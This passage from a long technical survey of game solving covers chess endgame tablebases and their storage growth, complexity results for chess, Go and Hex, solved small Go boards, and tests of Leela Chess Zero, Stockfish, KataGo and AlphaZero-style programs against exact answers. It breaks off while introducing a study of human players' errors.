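| 3 | 368,079 | | 25.8 KB | |
| 4 | 125 million | 340× | 4.3 MB | 167× |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207× | 980 MB | 228× |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146× | 160 GB | 164× |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112× | 18.4 TB | 115× |
| 8 | 38.2 quadrillion | 90× | 1.5–2 PB (estimate) | 82–109× |

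Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by 90. There are 2.5 times as many combinations of pieces as with seven, according to NULP's *Number of Chess endgames*, and the average table is 36 times as large. From five pieces on, storage has grown at nearly the same rate as the number of positions, so better compression hasn't reduced the storage needed per position. In checkers, adding two pieces multiplies the positions by about as much, because the board has only 32 playable squares and each side has two kinds of piece.

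The growth factor falls with every piece, for a simple reason. A new piece can be any of five types in either color, and with m pieces on the board it has 65 − m squares to choose from. But the same position arises whichever of the m − 2 pieces other than kings comes last, so the factor is roughly

10 × (65 − m) / (m − 2)

This estimate gives a factor of 95 for the eighth piece, slightly more than the true figure, mostly because it ignores that pawns can't stand on the first or last row. It predicts a factor of 80 for the ninth piece and 35 for the sixteenth. The number of positions to solve therefore grows steeply with each added piece, but somewhat more slowly than exponentially.

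How long would cheaper storage take to pay for another piece? Suppose that the budget stays the same, that a position always needs about a third of a bit, and that storage gets 30% cheaper every year. The price then has to fall by a factor of 90, which takes

ln 90 / −ln 0.7 = 4.50 / 0.357 ≈ 12.6 years

The answer depends heavily on how fast disk prices are assumed to fall. Corbit guessed in 2020 that disks for the eight-piece set would cost $1,000 to $2,000 within five years, which implies that prices would fall by at least 45% a year. De Man's worry about who would host the files suggests that Corbit's guess was too optimistic.

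| Yearly fall in storage cost | Years per piece at 90× | Years from 8 to 32 pieces at 90× each | Years from 8 pieces to the upper bound for all of chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28 | 665 | 426 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 303 | 194 |
| 45% | 7.5 | 181 | 116 |

The constant growth factor in the third column overshoots by at least 16 orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 90 another 24 times gives about 10^63 positions, but Tromp has proved that chess has at most 2^155, or about 10^46.7. The last column uses Tromp's bound instead. The count has to include promoted pieces, because promotions are legal moves and a tablebase that ignored them would contain errors. Without promoted pieces the number would be much smaller. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) puts it below 4 × 10^37.

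Even the last column is not a forecast, because storage prices can't keep falling for long enough to make a full table affordable. At a third of a bit each, 2^155 positions would need about 1.5 × 10^46 bits. At one silicon atom per bit, the storage would weigh about a hundredth as much as the Moon. The calculation leaves out the cost of computing the values. Nobody will solve chess by adding pieces to a tablebase until there are 32. A weak solution like the one for checkers would need only a small part of such a table.

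### Long wins and wrong verdicts

The tables contain wins that no human player would have found. With two knights against a pawn, forcing mate can take 115 moves. The longest six-piece win takes 262 moves, and the longest seven-piece win takes 549. In *Haworth's Law*, Haworth (2013) plotted the length of the longest mate against the number of pieces and found that it roughly doubles with each added piece. People therefore expected eight-piece wins of a thousand moves or more.

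Bourzutschky's results don't support that so far. Depth to conversion gives a fairer comparison, because early captures and promotions can inflate the number of moves to mate. By this measure, the record rose from 243 moves with six pieces to 517 with seven, but only to 584 with eight. Bourzutschky suspects that a crowded board offers more captures that cut the win short. The record may still rise, and he has underestimated it before. In *Eight-piece tablebases*, Rocky64 quotes him in 2021 as "quite confident" that the longest eight-piece win without pawns was 400 moves, but a year later he had found the 584-move win.

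Tablebases have also overturned some old beliefs about endgames. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz concluded that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker can't break down. In fact the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves. Experts also thought that two rooks could draw against a queen and bishop, and composers built puzzles on that belief. Almost all of those puzzles are faulty, because the queen and bishop win.

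Op1 has also corrected human verdicts on individual games. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew an ending that Petrosian could have won. In 2000, Peter Leko had a won position against Alexander Beliavsky that a standard rule of thumb would class as a draw. In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, however, op1 confirms that only one move drew, which analysts had taken about thirty years to establish.

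IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) checked an archive of Irish games against op1 and found 4,642 with a position it covers, either in play or in the notes. Many of the positions were trivial, but one came from a 1980 game in which Anthony McCarthy made a losing move in a drawn rook ending against Louis Roos. Roos missed the only winning reply, and McCarthy erred again ten moves later and lost. Anyone looking only at the result would think Roos had simply converted a two-pawn advantage. Such examples show that experts make errors that change the outcome, but they don't show how often, because people publish the surprising ones.

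The resources needed to build a tablebase also don't measure the resources needed to play well. The full eight-piece set would have about 77 times as many positions as op1, but would only about double the share of practical eight-piece endings with an exact answer. Much of the rest consists of positions like six knights against a lone king, an ending that de Man's program solved but hardly anyone will ever need. Good players don't need most of the table, and a 50,000-game test in *Tablebase suggestion* found no measurable rating gain from giving the chess program Stockfish the six-piece tables.

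ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position in which Black has only one winning move. A strong program with six-piece tables found the move after a minute on a laptop but rated Black's position as only slightly better. Only an eight-piece table established that the move wins.

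## Why chess and Go remain unsolved

Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, nearly 5 × 10^16 times as many as Othello. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) derives this estimate from a random sample. A program numbered 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements of pieces, which include every legal position, and picked two million at random. For each one, Tromp and other contributors either constructed a game that reaches it or proved that no game can. Between 5% and 6% were legal, which gives the total to within about 0.6%.

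In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. They capture groups of stones that have no empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, which has 171 digits.

| Game | Positions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | strongly solved |
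| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | weakly solved |
| Othello | 10^28 | weakly solved |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | unsolved |
| Go, 19×19 | 2.1 × 10^170 | unsolved |

A complete table is as far out of reach for Go as it is for chess. A weak solution needs only some of the positions, but the total number of positions is a poor guide to how many it needs, partly because Go requires a rule against endless repetition. Under one common version, positional superko, no move may recreate any earlier board position, so a move's legality depends on the whole history of the game. A 2×2 board has 57 legal positions but allows 386 billion different games.

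*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) presents a solver for Go with this rule. The solver took 1.5 billion steps to prove that Black wins by at least two points on a 1×12 board, which has only 141,209 legal positions. The corresponding proof on a 2×12 board took only slightly more steps, although that board has about 800,000 times as many positions.

Go also has no equivalent of the chess tablebases. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, points out that Go doesn't become simpler toward the end, so there are no small endings to start from.

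### What a doubling of compute buys

Suppose a program looks d plies ahead, and each extra ply multiplies the number of positions it must search by b, the effective branching factor. It then searches about b^d positions. A program that can afford N positions therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

and doubling N adds log 2 / log b plies. This gain is the same however large N already is. The tenth doubling adds as much depth as the first, but it takes 512 times as much additional compute.

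An average position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go. Without pruning, these are the values of the effective branching factor b. Alpha-beta pruning can at best reduce b to its square root.

| | Plies per doubling, no pruning | Plies per doubling, best pruning | Plies from a million times more compute, best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.20 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| Go | 0.13 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

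Programs can do better than this by storing results for positions that several move orders reach, and by recognizing early that a group of stones is safe. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, van der Werf and Winands describe the solver MIGOS, which searched 603 million positions to a depth of 23 plies to solve 5×5 Go. This implies an effective branching factor of about 2.4, although the first player has 25 points to choose from. At that rate, doubling the number of positions searched adds about 0.8 plies.

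Searching deeper doesn't always bring a program closer to the correct answer. On the 3×7 Go board, MIGOS found at 23 plies that Black wins by five points, which human analysts also believed. The result didn't change until 39 plies, when the program found that Black can capture everything and win by all 21 points. Its average branching factor on this board was about 1.66, so the 16 additional plies correspond to nearly twelve doublings of compute.

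A program that only has to play well can reduce b further by skipping moves that look bad. This lets it search deeper with the same compute, but its result is no longer a proof, because a skipped move may be the best one.

### Theorems about boards of every size

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Standard chess has only one size, so theorists consider chess on n×n boards with more pieces and ask how long it takes to determine the value of a given position.

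Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to an n×n board, takes exponential time in the worst case. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. The Go proof assumes the basic ko rule, which only forbids recapturing immediately in a way that restores the previous position. It doesn't cover superko rules, which forbid recreating any earlier position.

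All three problems are EXPTIME-complete, which means that a computer can solve them in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently translated into them. Some of those problems are known to need exponential time, so these three do as well. No method for solving n×n chess can therefore have a running time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes, and Hex is at least as hard as any of them. Hex needs little memory because each move fills a cell, so a game on an n-by-n board lasts at most n² moves and a program can explore one line at a time. Games of generalized chess can last exponentially long, since Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version has no fifty-move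 rule. Reisch's theorem rules out a polynomial-time method for Hex only if some problem in PSPACE takes more than polynomial time, which most complexity theorists believe is the case.

None of these theorems sets a minimum amount of work for standard chess or 19×19 Go, because they describe how the work grows as n increases, and n is fixed at 8 for chess and 19 for Go. If chess is a draw, a program that only prints "draw" correctly gives the value of the starting position. No theorem rules out such a program, though nobody knows whether its answer is right.

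The theorems also concern the worst case. Their proofs construct elaborate positions that encode other hard problems, and such positions may never arise in a real game. Finally, the theorems concern exact answers, so they don't rule out a player who errs in one position in a million, or only in positions that opponents can't reach.

So we can't use theory to calculate how large a program's gap to optimal play is at a given level of compute, by any measure. Theory does rule out a single polynomial-time program, whether learned or written by hand, that gives the right value for every position on every size of board. This result doesn't cover a separate neural network trained for each size, because training could take exponentially long.

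### Solved Go boards

Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved 5×5 Go in 2003. Black, who moves first, wins the whole board. The proof took 2.7 hours then and less than 15 minutes by 2009, about eleven times faster. A better search reduced the number of positions examined by 40%, a factor of 1.7, and faster machines and code account for the rest of the speedup.

By then, van der Werf and Winands had solved most rectangular Go boards with up to 30 points. Human analysts had already published values for several of these boards, and many of those values were wrong.

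| Board | Black's winning margin, human analysis | Proved with basic ko | Proved with positional superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

Experts correctly predicted that checkers and Othello were draws. On small Go boards, they mostly picked the right winner but underestimated the margin every time. The margin matters because White ordinarily receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. With a komi of 6.5, the experts' estimate for the 4×6 board would give White the win, but Black wins with optimal play.

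The last column comes from Kharma and Schintke, who found the first superko values for 23 boards. One of these boards is 3×10, which Black wins by eight points. MIGOS had searched it for two months without finding an upper limit. Kharma and Schintke's solver proved the 5×5 result in 16 minutes with six threads. The previous best program for superko took 5.25 hours with six processes, though on slower hardware.

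On the 4×7 board, a small difference in the rules lowers Black's score by 16 points. When Kharma and Schintke replayed the published optimal line with superko, they found a reply for White that leads to a fight over a single stone. White captures the stone, and Black can't recapture because that would recreate an earlier position. Every other move endangers Black's own group, so Black passes. White passes too, and the game ends with White's stones still alive. Under the earlier rules, Black's pass would lift the ban, and Black could then recapture and win the whole board.

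Van der Werf and Winands expected programs like theirs to solve 6×6 Go within five years. The University of Alberta course notes *review interactive way to go 11-19* list solving all the 6×6 openings as a possible student project that needs only coding because the theory already exists. But 6×6 Go was still unsolved in October 2026.

Kharma and Schintke found that the work of solving a Go board grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, and they estimate that 6×6 would take 50 days or more on their 192-thread machine. Scaling up from the 18.7 hours that 5×6 took gives two and a half months to two years. They call 6×6 beyond reach without a qualitative advance, but many organizations could afford it if the growth rate holds. For 7×7, the same calculation gives 4,600 years to 7 million years. At 19×19, even the slower growth rate would multiply the work for 5×6 by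 10^110.

Some people regard 7×7 Go as solved in practice. *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) reported that the Chinese professional Li Zhe had worked out a nine-point win for Black, through human analysis rather than a computer proof. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, later built opening books for small boards and also arrived at nine points under Chinese-style scoring. The main lines in its 7×7 book hardly changed over the first five to seven moves as the book grew fifty times larger.

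That makes nine points likely but doesn't prove it. Fifty times more analysis is less than six doublings, and on the 3×7 board MIGOS gave the same wrong answer for twice that many doublings. KataGo judges positions far better than MIGOS did, so its stable answer is stronger evidence, but its assessments on larger boards have changed several times. A February 2026 update made the 9×9 books about 70% larger and changed some lines from draws to wins or losses, or vice versa.

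Researchers have also made progress on restricted versions of both games, though the results are far from a solution of either full game. In 7×7 Killall-Go, Black starts with two stones and must kill every white stone to win. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes a solver for this variant that combines search with a neural network. The training resembles AlphaZero's, but the network predicts how much work a proof will take instead of who will win. Experts believe White wins, but solvers have so far proved only individual openings. In Los Alamos chess, a variant on a 6×6 board, *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* proves that Black wins in 21 moves from one early position of a 1956 game.

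### How far structure can replace search

Nim shows that a game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to play perfectly. With a hundred heaps of up to a thousand counters, it has about 10^300 positions, far more than Go, but anyone can play it perfectly with pencil and paper. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the binary numbers are 011, 101 and 111. Only the last column has an odd number of ones, so taking one counter from any heap wins.

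The formula works because the heaps don't affect one another and both players have the same moves available. By a more general theorem, every position in a game of this type is equivalent to a Nim heap if the player who moves last wins. Chess and Go don't qualify, because each player moves only their own pieces or places only their own stones. Even in games that qualify, finding the equivalent heap can take a long search if the position doesn't split into smaller parts.

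The strategy-stealing argument for Hex requires no search, and a version of it works for Go without komi. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the first move and use it. Van der Werf and Winands' results are consistent with this, since White wins on none of their boards. But as in Hex, the argument doesn't reveal a winning move, and it fails once White receives komi, because the players' situations are no longer the same. It also fails in chess, where players can't pass and in some positions would lose only because they have to move. Even in Hex, it doesn't help with most positions that arise after the start, which is why the game can be PSPACE-complete although the winner from an empty board is known.

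Splitting a position into independent parts works better in Go. Late in a game, walls of safe stones may divide the board into separate regions. Ten regions with a thousand positions each can combine into 10^30 positions of the whole board, but a program that analyzes the regions separately needs to examine only 10,000. Because a player may answer a move in one region by playing in another, the program needs to know more than whether each region is a win or a loss. It calculates what each side gains by moving first in each region, using a form of arithmetic that lets it add these values together.

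Haque and colleagues used this method to solve endgames that still cause KataGo trouble. The problems came from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, who designed them to split cleanly into separate regions. In ordinary games, the regions usually separate only near the end. Fights over repeated captures can also connect them, because a threat in one region can decide a fight in another. Even with splitting, some endgames remain hard. Tromp and Farnebäck list Go endgames among the problems that others have proved PSPACE-complete.

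Splitting the board into parts works much better when walls are permanent, as in NoGo, a relative of Go in which players never remove stones. Du and Müller (2024) used this method to solve NoGo on every strip up to 1×39, twelve more boards than earlier work had solved, and their solver's lead over older ones grew with the length of the strip. In ordinary Go, where captures can reopen a closed region, the longest strip that Kharma and Schintke solved is 1×18.

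Tromp and Farnebäck used a shortcut to count Go positions. Their program built up the board point by point and kept only a summary of the boundary, which recorded the color of each point, which stones still needed an empty neighbor, and which of those were connected. Partial boards with the same summary can be completed in the same ways, so the program could count them together. It needed at most 363 billion summaries at a time to count 2 × 10^170 positions. A similar summary wouldn't be enough to tell who wins, because a stone in one corner can decide the outcome of a chain of forced captures that starts in the opposite corner.

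AI might still find structure that people have missed. So far, the learned parts of these solvers mostly set the order of the search. Kharma and Schintke trained a small statistical model on their solver's own proofs, and it reduced the search on their test positions by a factor of 4.7, equivalent to a little over two doublings of compute. A theorem helped far more. It establishes when a proof found along one sequence of moves remains valid after another, and it reduced the search on the 3×7 board by a factor of almost 6,000, or more than twelve doublings. Most of that gain, however, only restored the ability to reuse results, which the superko rule had taken away.

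## Strong programs and human players checked against exact answers

Researchers can grade a chess or Go program against perfect play only on the solved parts of the game. They take positions whose value they know, have a player choose a move in each, and count the errors that change the outcome.

An early test of this kind used awari, an African board game. *Awari game score database* (Romein, 2024) summarizes the rules. Twelve pits hold 48 seeds. A player empties one of their own six pits and sows the seeds one by one into the pits that follow, capturing if the last seed brings an opponent's pit to two or three. Whoever captures more than 24 seeds wins.

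At the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London, the programs Marvin and Softwari played an eight-game awari match. Both had opening books and complete databases for positions with up to 34 seeds, and people expected them to play almost perfectly. Two years later, John Romein and Henri Bal of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam calculated the value of all 889,063,398,406 positions and found that awari is a draw. According to The Register (2002), the calculation took 51 hours on 72 processors. Romein and Bal then checked the two programs' moves against these values. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that Marvin had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

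Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible, so some of the wrong moves didn't change the result. But three of the eight games had a winner. Since awari is a draw with perfect play, the loser of each must have made at least one error that did change the result. Marvin, the less accurate program, won the match by 4.5 to 3.5.

### Leela Chess Zero in chess endings

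Haque and colleagues ran a much larger test. They had Leela Chess Zero choose a move in more than 20 million positions from nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They used a weak network, which had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play, and a strong one, which was the best of its series in May 2021. Each network played first without search, choosing the move it gave the highest probability, and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations per move. Testing the queen-against-queen ending alone took 30 days.

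In the thesis version of the study, Haque and colleagues give these numbers of outcome-changing errors, with both kings left out of the names of the endings:

| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
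| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| All six four-piece endings | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 79,991 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

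Without search, the weak network errs in 10% of the four-piece positions and the strong one in 0.23%. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network errs in one position in about 230,000. Even without search, the strong network makes fewer errors than the weak one does with 1,600 simulations, so training replaced a good deal of search here.

The strong network also gains more from each doubling of search. Going from 400 to 800 and then to 1,600 simulations cuts its errors in four-piece endings from 714 to 249 to 89, a factor of about 2.8 per doubling. The weak network's errors fall from 171,936 to 115,659 to 79,991, a factor of about 1.5. If those rates held, the strong network would need a little over four more doublings to get below one error, and the weak one about thirty. The rates may well not hold, because the errors that survive a search tend to be harder to eliminate with more search.

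Haque and colleagues also took a random 1% of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. An error was possible in 830,716 of them. The strong network erred in 1.857% of these without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. From 400 simulations on, each doubling cut errors by a factor of about 1.8, less than in the four-piece endings. The error rate with 1,600 simulations is about 65 times the four-piece average, but this ratio overstates the effect of a fifth piece, because Haque and colleagues picked this ending partly for its difficulty.

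A long win isn't necessarily hard to find. In the position with the longest win in that five-piece ending, 131 plies, the strong network finds a winning first move without search. Its errors without search are most common at distances from mate that few positions share, and its training probably included few such positions. Search corrects nearly all errors in positions close to mate, and most of the remaining errors are in positions further from mate.

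### When more search makes the move worse

In some positions, the network's first choice is right and the search replaces it with a mistake. In one ending with a pawn on each side, White wins by pushing the pawn, but a particular king move only draws. The strong network gives the push a slightly higher probability, 0.356 against 0.348, but its estimate of the final result is slightly better after the king move, 0.146 against 0.105. With 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, the program plays the king move and misses the win.

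The selection formula for AlphaZero-style programs explains this. As visits accumulate, the network's move probabilities count for less, and the search depends more on the average result found after each move, which consists mostly of the network's estimates. If those estimates are wrong throughout the positions that follow a move, averaging more of them doesn't help. In the pawn ending, after about 2,200 simulations, the search reaches positions where both pawns have become queens and White can force a win. The network rates these positions above 0.99, and from 2,700 simulations on, the program pushes the pawn.

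Some positions take far longer. In one with queen and rook against queen, the program finds a winning move without search and with up to 36 simulations, but then plays a drawing move until 80,187 simulations, a span of eleven doublings of search compute. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish in which White can force mate in five moves, but Leela's search had not found the mate after more than a million positions. They note that alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly, because it rules out moves only after refuting them, while Leela's search concentrates on the moves its network rates highly.

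### Stockfish, and a newer test

Stockfish combines alpha-beta search with a small, fast network that scores positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared it with Leela on endings with three to five pieces. Using only their networks, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some endings showed larger differences. In won positions with rook against rook, Stockfish erred in 1.63% and Leela in 0.23%. In drawn positions with queen and rook against a pawn, Leela did worse, erring in 3.44% compared with Stockfish's 0.54%.

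Sadmine and colleagues then let Leela and Stockfish search 400 positions per move in a few of the four-piece endings. Both improved a lot and the gap narrowed, but Leela stayed ahead. The comparison probably understates Stockfish's strength, because they set it to a rating of 2850. Zhou and Riis give 3555 for an earlier version at full strength.

Some errors by Stockfish's network would surprise a human player. In 87% of the won positions it misplays with queen and rook against a pawn, White is attacking the pawn, which a person would usually take.

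Both studies used programs that are now several years old, and current versions probably make fewer errors. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (November 2026) tests networks with rules of thumb built in by hand. One such network forces mate with king and queen against king from only 29.16% of positions when tested against every possible defense. The rules of thumb did even worse in the rook ending, but a second version that reads exact distances to mate from a stored table always wins that ending, in at most 16 moves.

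Leela's strong network, by contrast, made no errors in any of the 45,435 test positions from these two endings when playing without search. It evidently learned something in training that the hand-written rules don't capture. But Haque and colleagues graded one move at a time, and a program can play only moves that preserve the win without ever delivering mate.

These error rates are hard to extrapolate to a full game of chess. The tests may understate the programs' strength, because they give every position equal weight, although most hardly ever occur in play, and a network trained on whole games probably does worst on unfamiliar positions. They may also overstate it, because a search from a four-piece position soon reaches mates, captures and promotions that settle the result, while a search from the opening does not. The two effects could differ greatly in size, and nobody has an exact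 solver for the middlegame that could measure them.

### KataGo in solved Go endgames

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems that Berlekamp and Wolfe composed to be difficult, using an exact solver that splits the board into independent regions. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Many have only one or two correct moves. Husna and Müller added easier positions by playing some problems out perfectly and removing regions from one. They tested a weak and a strong network, averaging over five runs.

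| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, regions walled off | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Problem with regions removed | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

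The table gives the share of correct moves. As with Leela, a short search helps the strong network more than the weak one on the hard problems. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits per move. The weak network's success rate rose steadily, though only to about 60% on the hard problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

Each hard set has only 22 problems, so each problem accounts for 4.5 percentage points and a few could produce the decline. Still, a thousandfold increase in search compute should have helped if the program had been close to evaluating these positions correctly. In one problem, KataGo suggested three different losing moves in different searches. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to one of the three. In another problem, it settled on a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to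 a losing one. It rated winning and losing moves about equally high there, so its choice was partly due to chance.

The chess endings hint at why search helps less in the Go problems. In the pawn ending, the search eventually reached positions that the network evaluated correctly, and those evaluations corrected the first move. A solution to one of the Go problems can run to more than 60 moves spread over many small regions, and the players can switch between regions at almost any point. KataGo's search probably never reaches positions that its network can evaluate reliably.

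Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from winning positions, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. KataGo won 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions and all the games from the problem with regions removed. With only 100 visits, it chose a correct move in 98.3% of the perfect-game positions. If mistakes were independent, that accuracy would give it about a 90% chance of making six correct moves in a row.

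Exact answers now exist for some other Go positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyzes 83 solved problems on the full 19×19 board, in which a player must save or kill a group of stones. An earlier solver had solved 11. The study proposes such solutions as a standard for judging AlphaZero-style programs. It notes that one of these programs, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn early.

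### Does KataGo care about the margin?

In most tests, any move that keeps the result counts as correct. Husna and Müller also asked whether KataGo finds the most valuable move. Their solver measures how much each move improves the player's position, and in 470 of the easier positions one move is at least as good as every other by this measure.

| Strong network, 100 visits | Positions | Chose a winning move | Chose the most valuable move |
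|---|---|---|---|
| From perfect games | 125 | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Problem with regions removed | 345 | 100% | 73.8% |

They conclude that KataGo concentrates on finding any win. That suggests it is indifferent to margin, as one would expect from a program that learned mainly to win. KataGo plays the second set perfectly if only winning counts, but in a quarter of the positions it gains less than it could. Whether it looks like a maximizer therefore depends on the scoring, as it does for a chess program that shuffles its pieces in a won position.

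The evidence for indifference isn't strong, though. White's margin in the underlying problems is only half a point, so giving up a whole point would lose the game. A winning move that isn't the most valuable one may therefore lose no points against perfect replies. The advantage of the most valuable move is that it would remain at least as good if someone added other regions to the board.

KataGo may also misjudge which move is worth more. Husna and Müller found that it misjudges long corridors of similar value and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. In the second set, adding 100 visits increased how often it chose the most valuable move only from 72.8% to 73.8%. The moves alone don't show whether KataGo misjudges a difference in value or disregards it, and Husna and Müller say that their experiments were not detailed enough to explain the result.

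### Programs trained on Connect Four and Chomp

Leela and KataGo learned games that nobody has solved, so their tests cover only the endings. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on games that an exact solver could evaluate from the first move. In Connect Four, their plain program matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. It missed at least once in each of 60 games, and on average the first miss came within the first two moves. In positions reached by random moves, it matched the solver in only 33 of 56.

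The solver favors quicker wins and slower losses, so a miss does not always change the outcome. Kong and colleagues print one of the games with the exact score of each move. Eight of the 39 moves are misses. Five change the result, and three change only how long the game should last. The first player's opening move turns a forced win into a forced loss. The second player then gives away a win twice, and the first player wins.

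Chomp has a simple winning strategy on square boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies on one arm whatever the opponent does on the other. In sample games on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the plain program followed this strategy without a mistake. Adding a column breaks the symmetry that the strategy relies on. The program got the first move wrong in every game on the 9×10 and 10×11 boards, and where a winning move existed, it matched the solver on 60.9% of moves on the 9×10 board and 47.4% on the 10×11 board.

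Kong and colleagues then kept the self-play and the search the same but added a term to the usual training targets that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the moves the solver rated best. In Connect Four, the match rate rose from 78.5% to 84.9% and the first miss came about four moves later, but still no game was flawless. In Chomp, the match rate rose to 94.8% on the 9×10 board and to 100% on the 10×11 board.

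The network was therefore capable of much better play than it had learned from its own games. Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gives too weak a signal about which moves are exactly right. Their remedy requires a solver, so it can't be used for chess or Go as a whole.

The training was also very small compared with AlphaZero's. The Connect Four program learned from 20 rounds of 700 games and the Chomp programs from 10 rounds, each in three separate training runs. Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks and did not vary the amount of search. Their 78.5% in Connect Four came from a small amount of training, and we can't tell from it whether more training would have closed the gap or where progress would have stopped.

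### The parity problem in Nim

Zhou and Riis argue that some games would remain hard to learn this way even with more training. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and then with a sixth and a seventh heap. Because a formula gives the winner in Nim, they could check the network's evaluation of any position.

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | How often the network named the right winner |
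|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

Guessing also gives about 50%. With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was hardly better than random either.

Nim is difficult for a network to learn because its formula depends on parity, which here means whether each column of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. Changing one digit reverses the parity of its column, so seeing all the digits but one gives no information about the answer. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. A network can learn to judge this gradually because even a rough rule predicts results better than chance. A rough rule for parity predicts nothing, so training has little to build on, and wrong labels from early self-play games make learning even harder.

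In the seven-heap game, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training, then leveled off. The program had learned to beat weaker versions of itself while its network still evaluated positions no better than chance. A rising self-play rating is therefore poor evidence that a program is approaching perfect play.

The failure has little to do with the size of the game. Retrograde analysis could work through 645,120 positions almost immediately, and checkers has nearly a million billion times as many. But Zhou and Riis used small networks and at most 100 simulations per move, so their experiments don't rule out that far more compute would have helped. A different input might also help. Riis has proposed giving the network several recent positions, so that the input includes what changed. Kong and colleagues tried this in Chomp, where it lowered the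 match rate on 9×10 from 60.9% to 48.3% and made almost no difference on 10×11. They point out that a move in Chomp can remove a large part of the board, while a move in Nim changes only one heap.

Parity also matters in chess, mainly in endings where the player who runs out of waiting moves loses. Zhou and Riis composed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But its estimates of the result were right, and searching three positions was enough for Leela to switch to the winning move. Search can easily handle small parity problems, which may be why they rarely show up in Leela's results.

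### Human players

Anderson and colleagues also checked human players against exact answers. They collected 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by players in international tournaments, all from recorded games and in positions with at most six pieces. They described each decision by its difficulty, the player's skill and the time available.

For difficulty, they used the share of legal moves that are errors, which they call the blunder potential. It equals the chance that a player who moves at random would go wrong. Writing β for this share, they found that a simple formula roughly fits the error rates:

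error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

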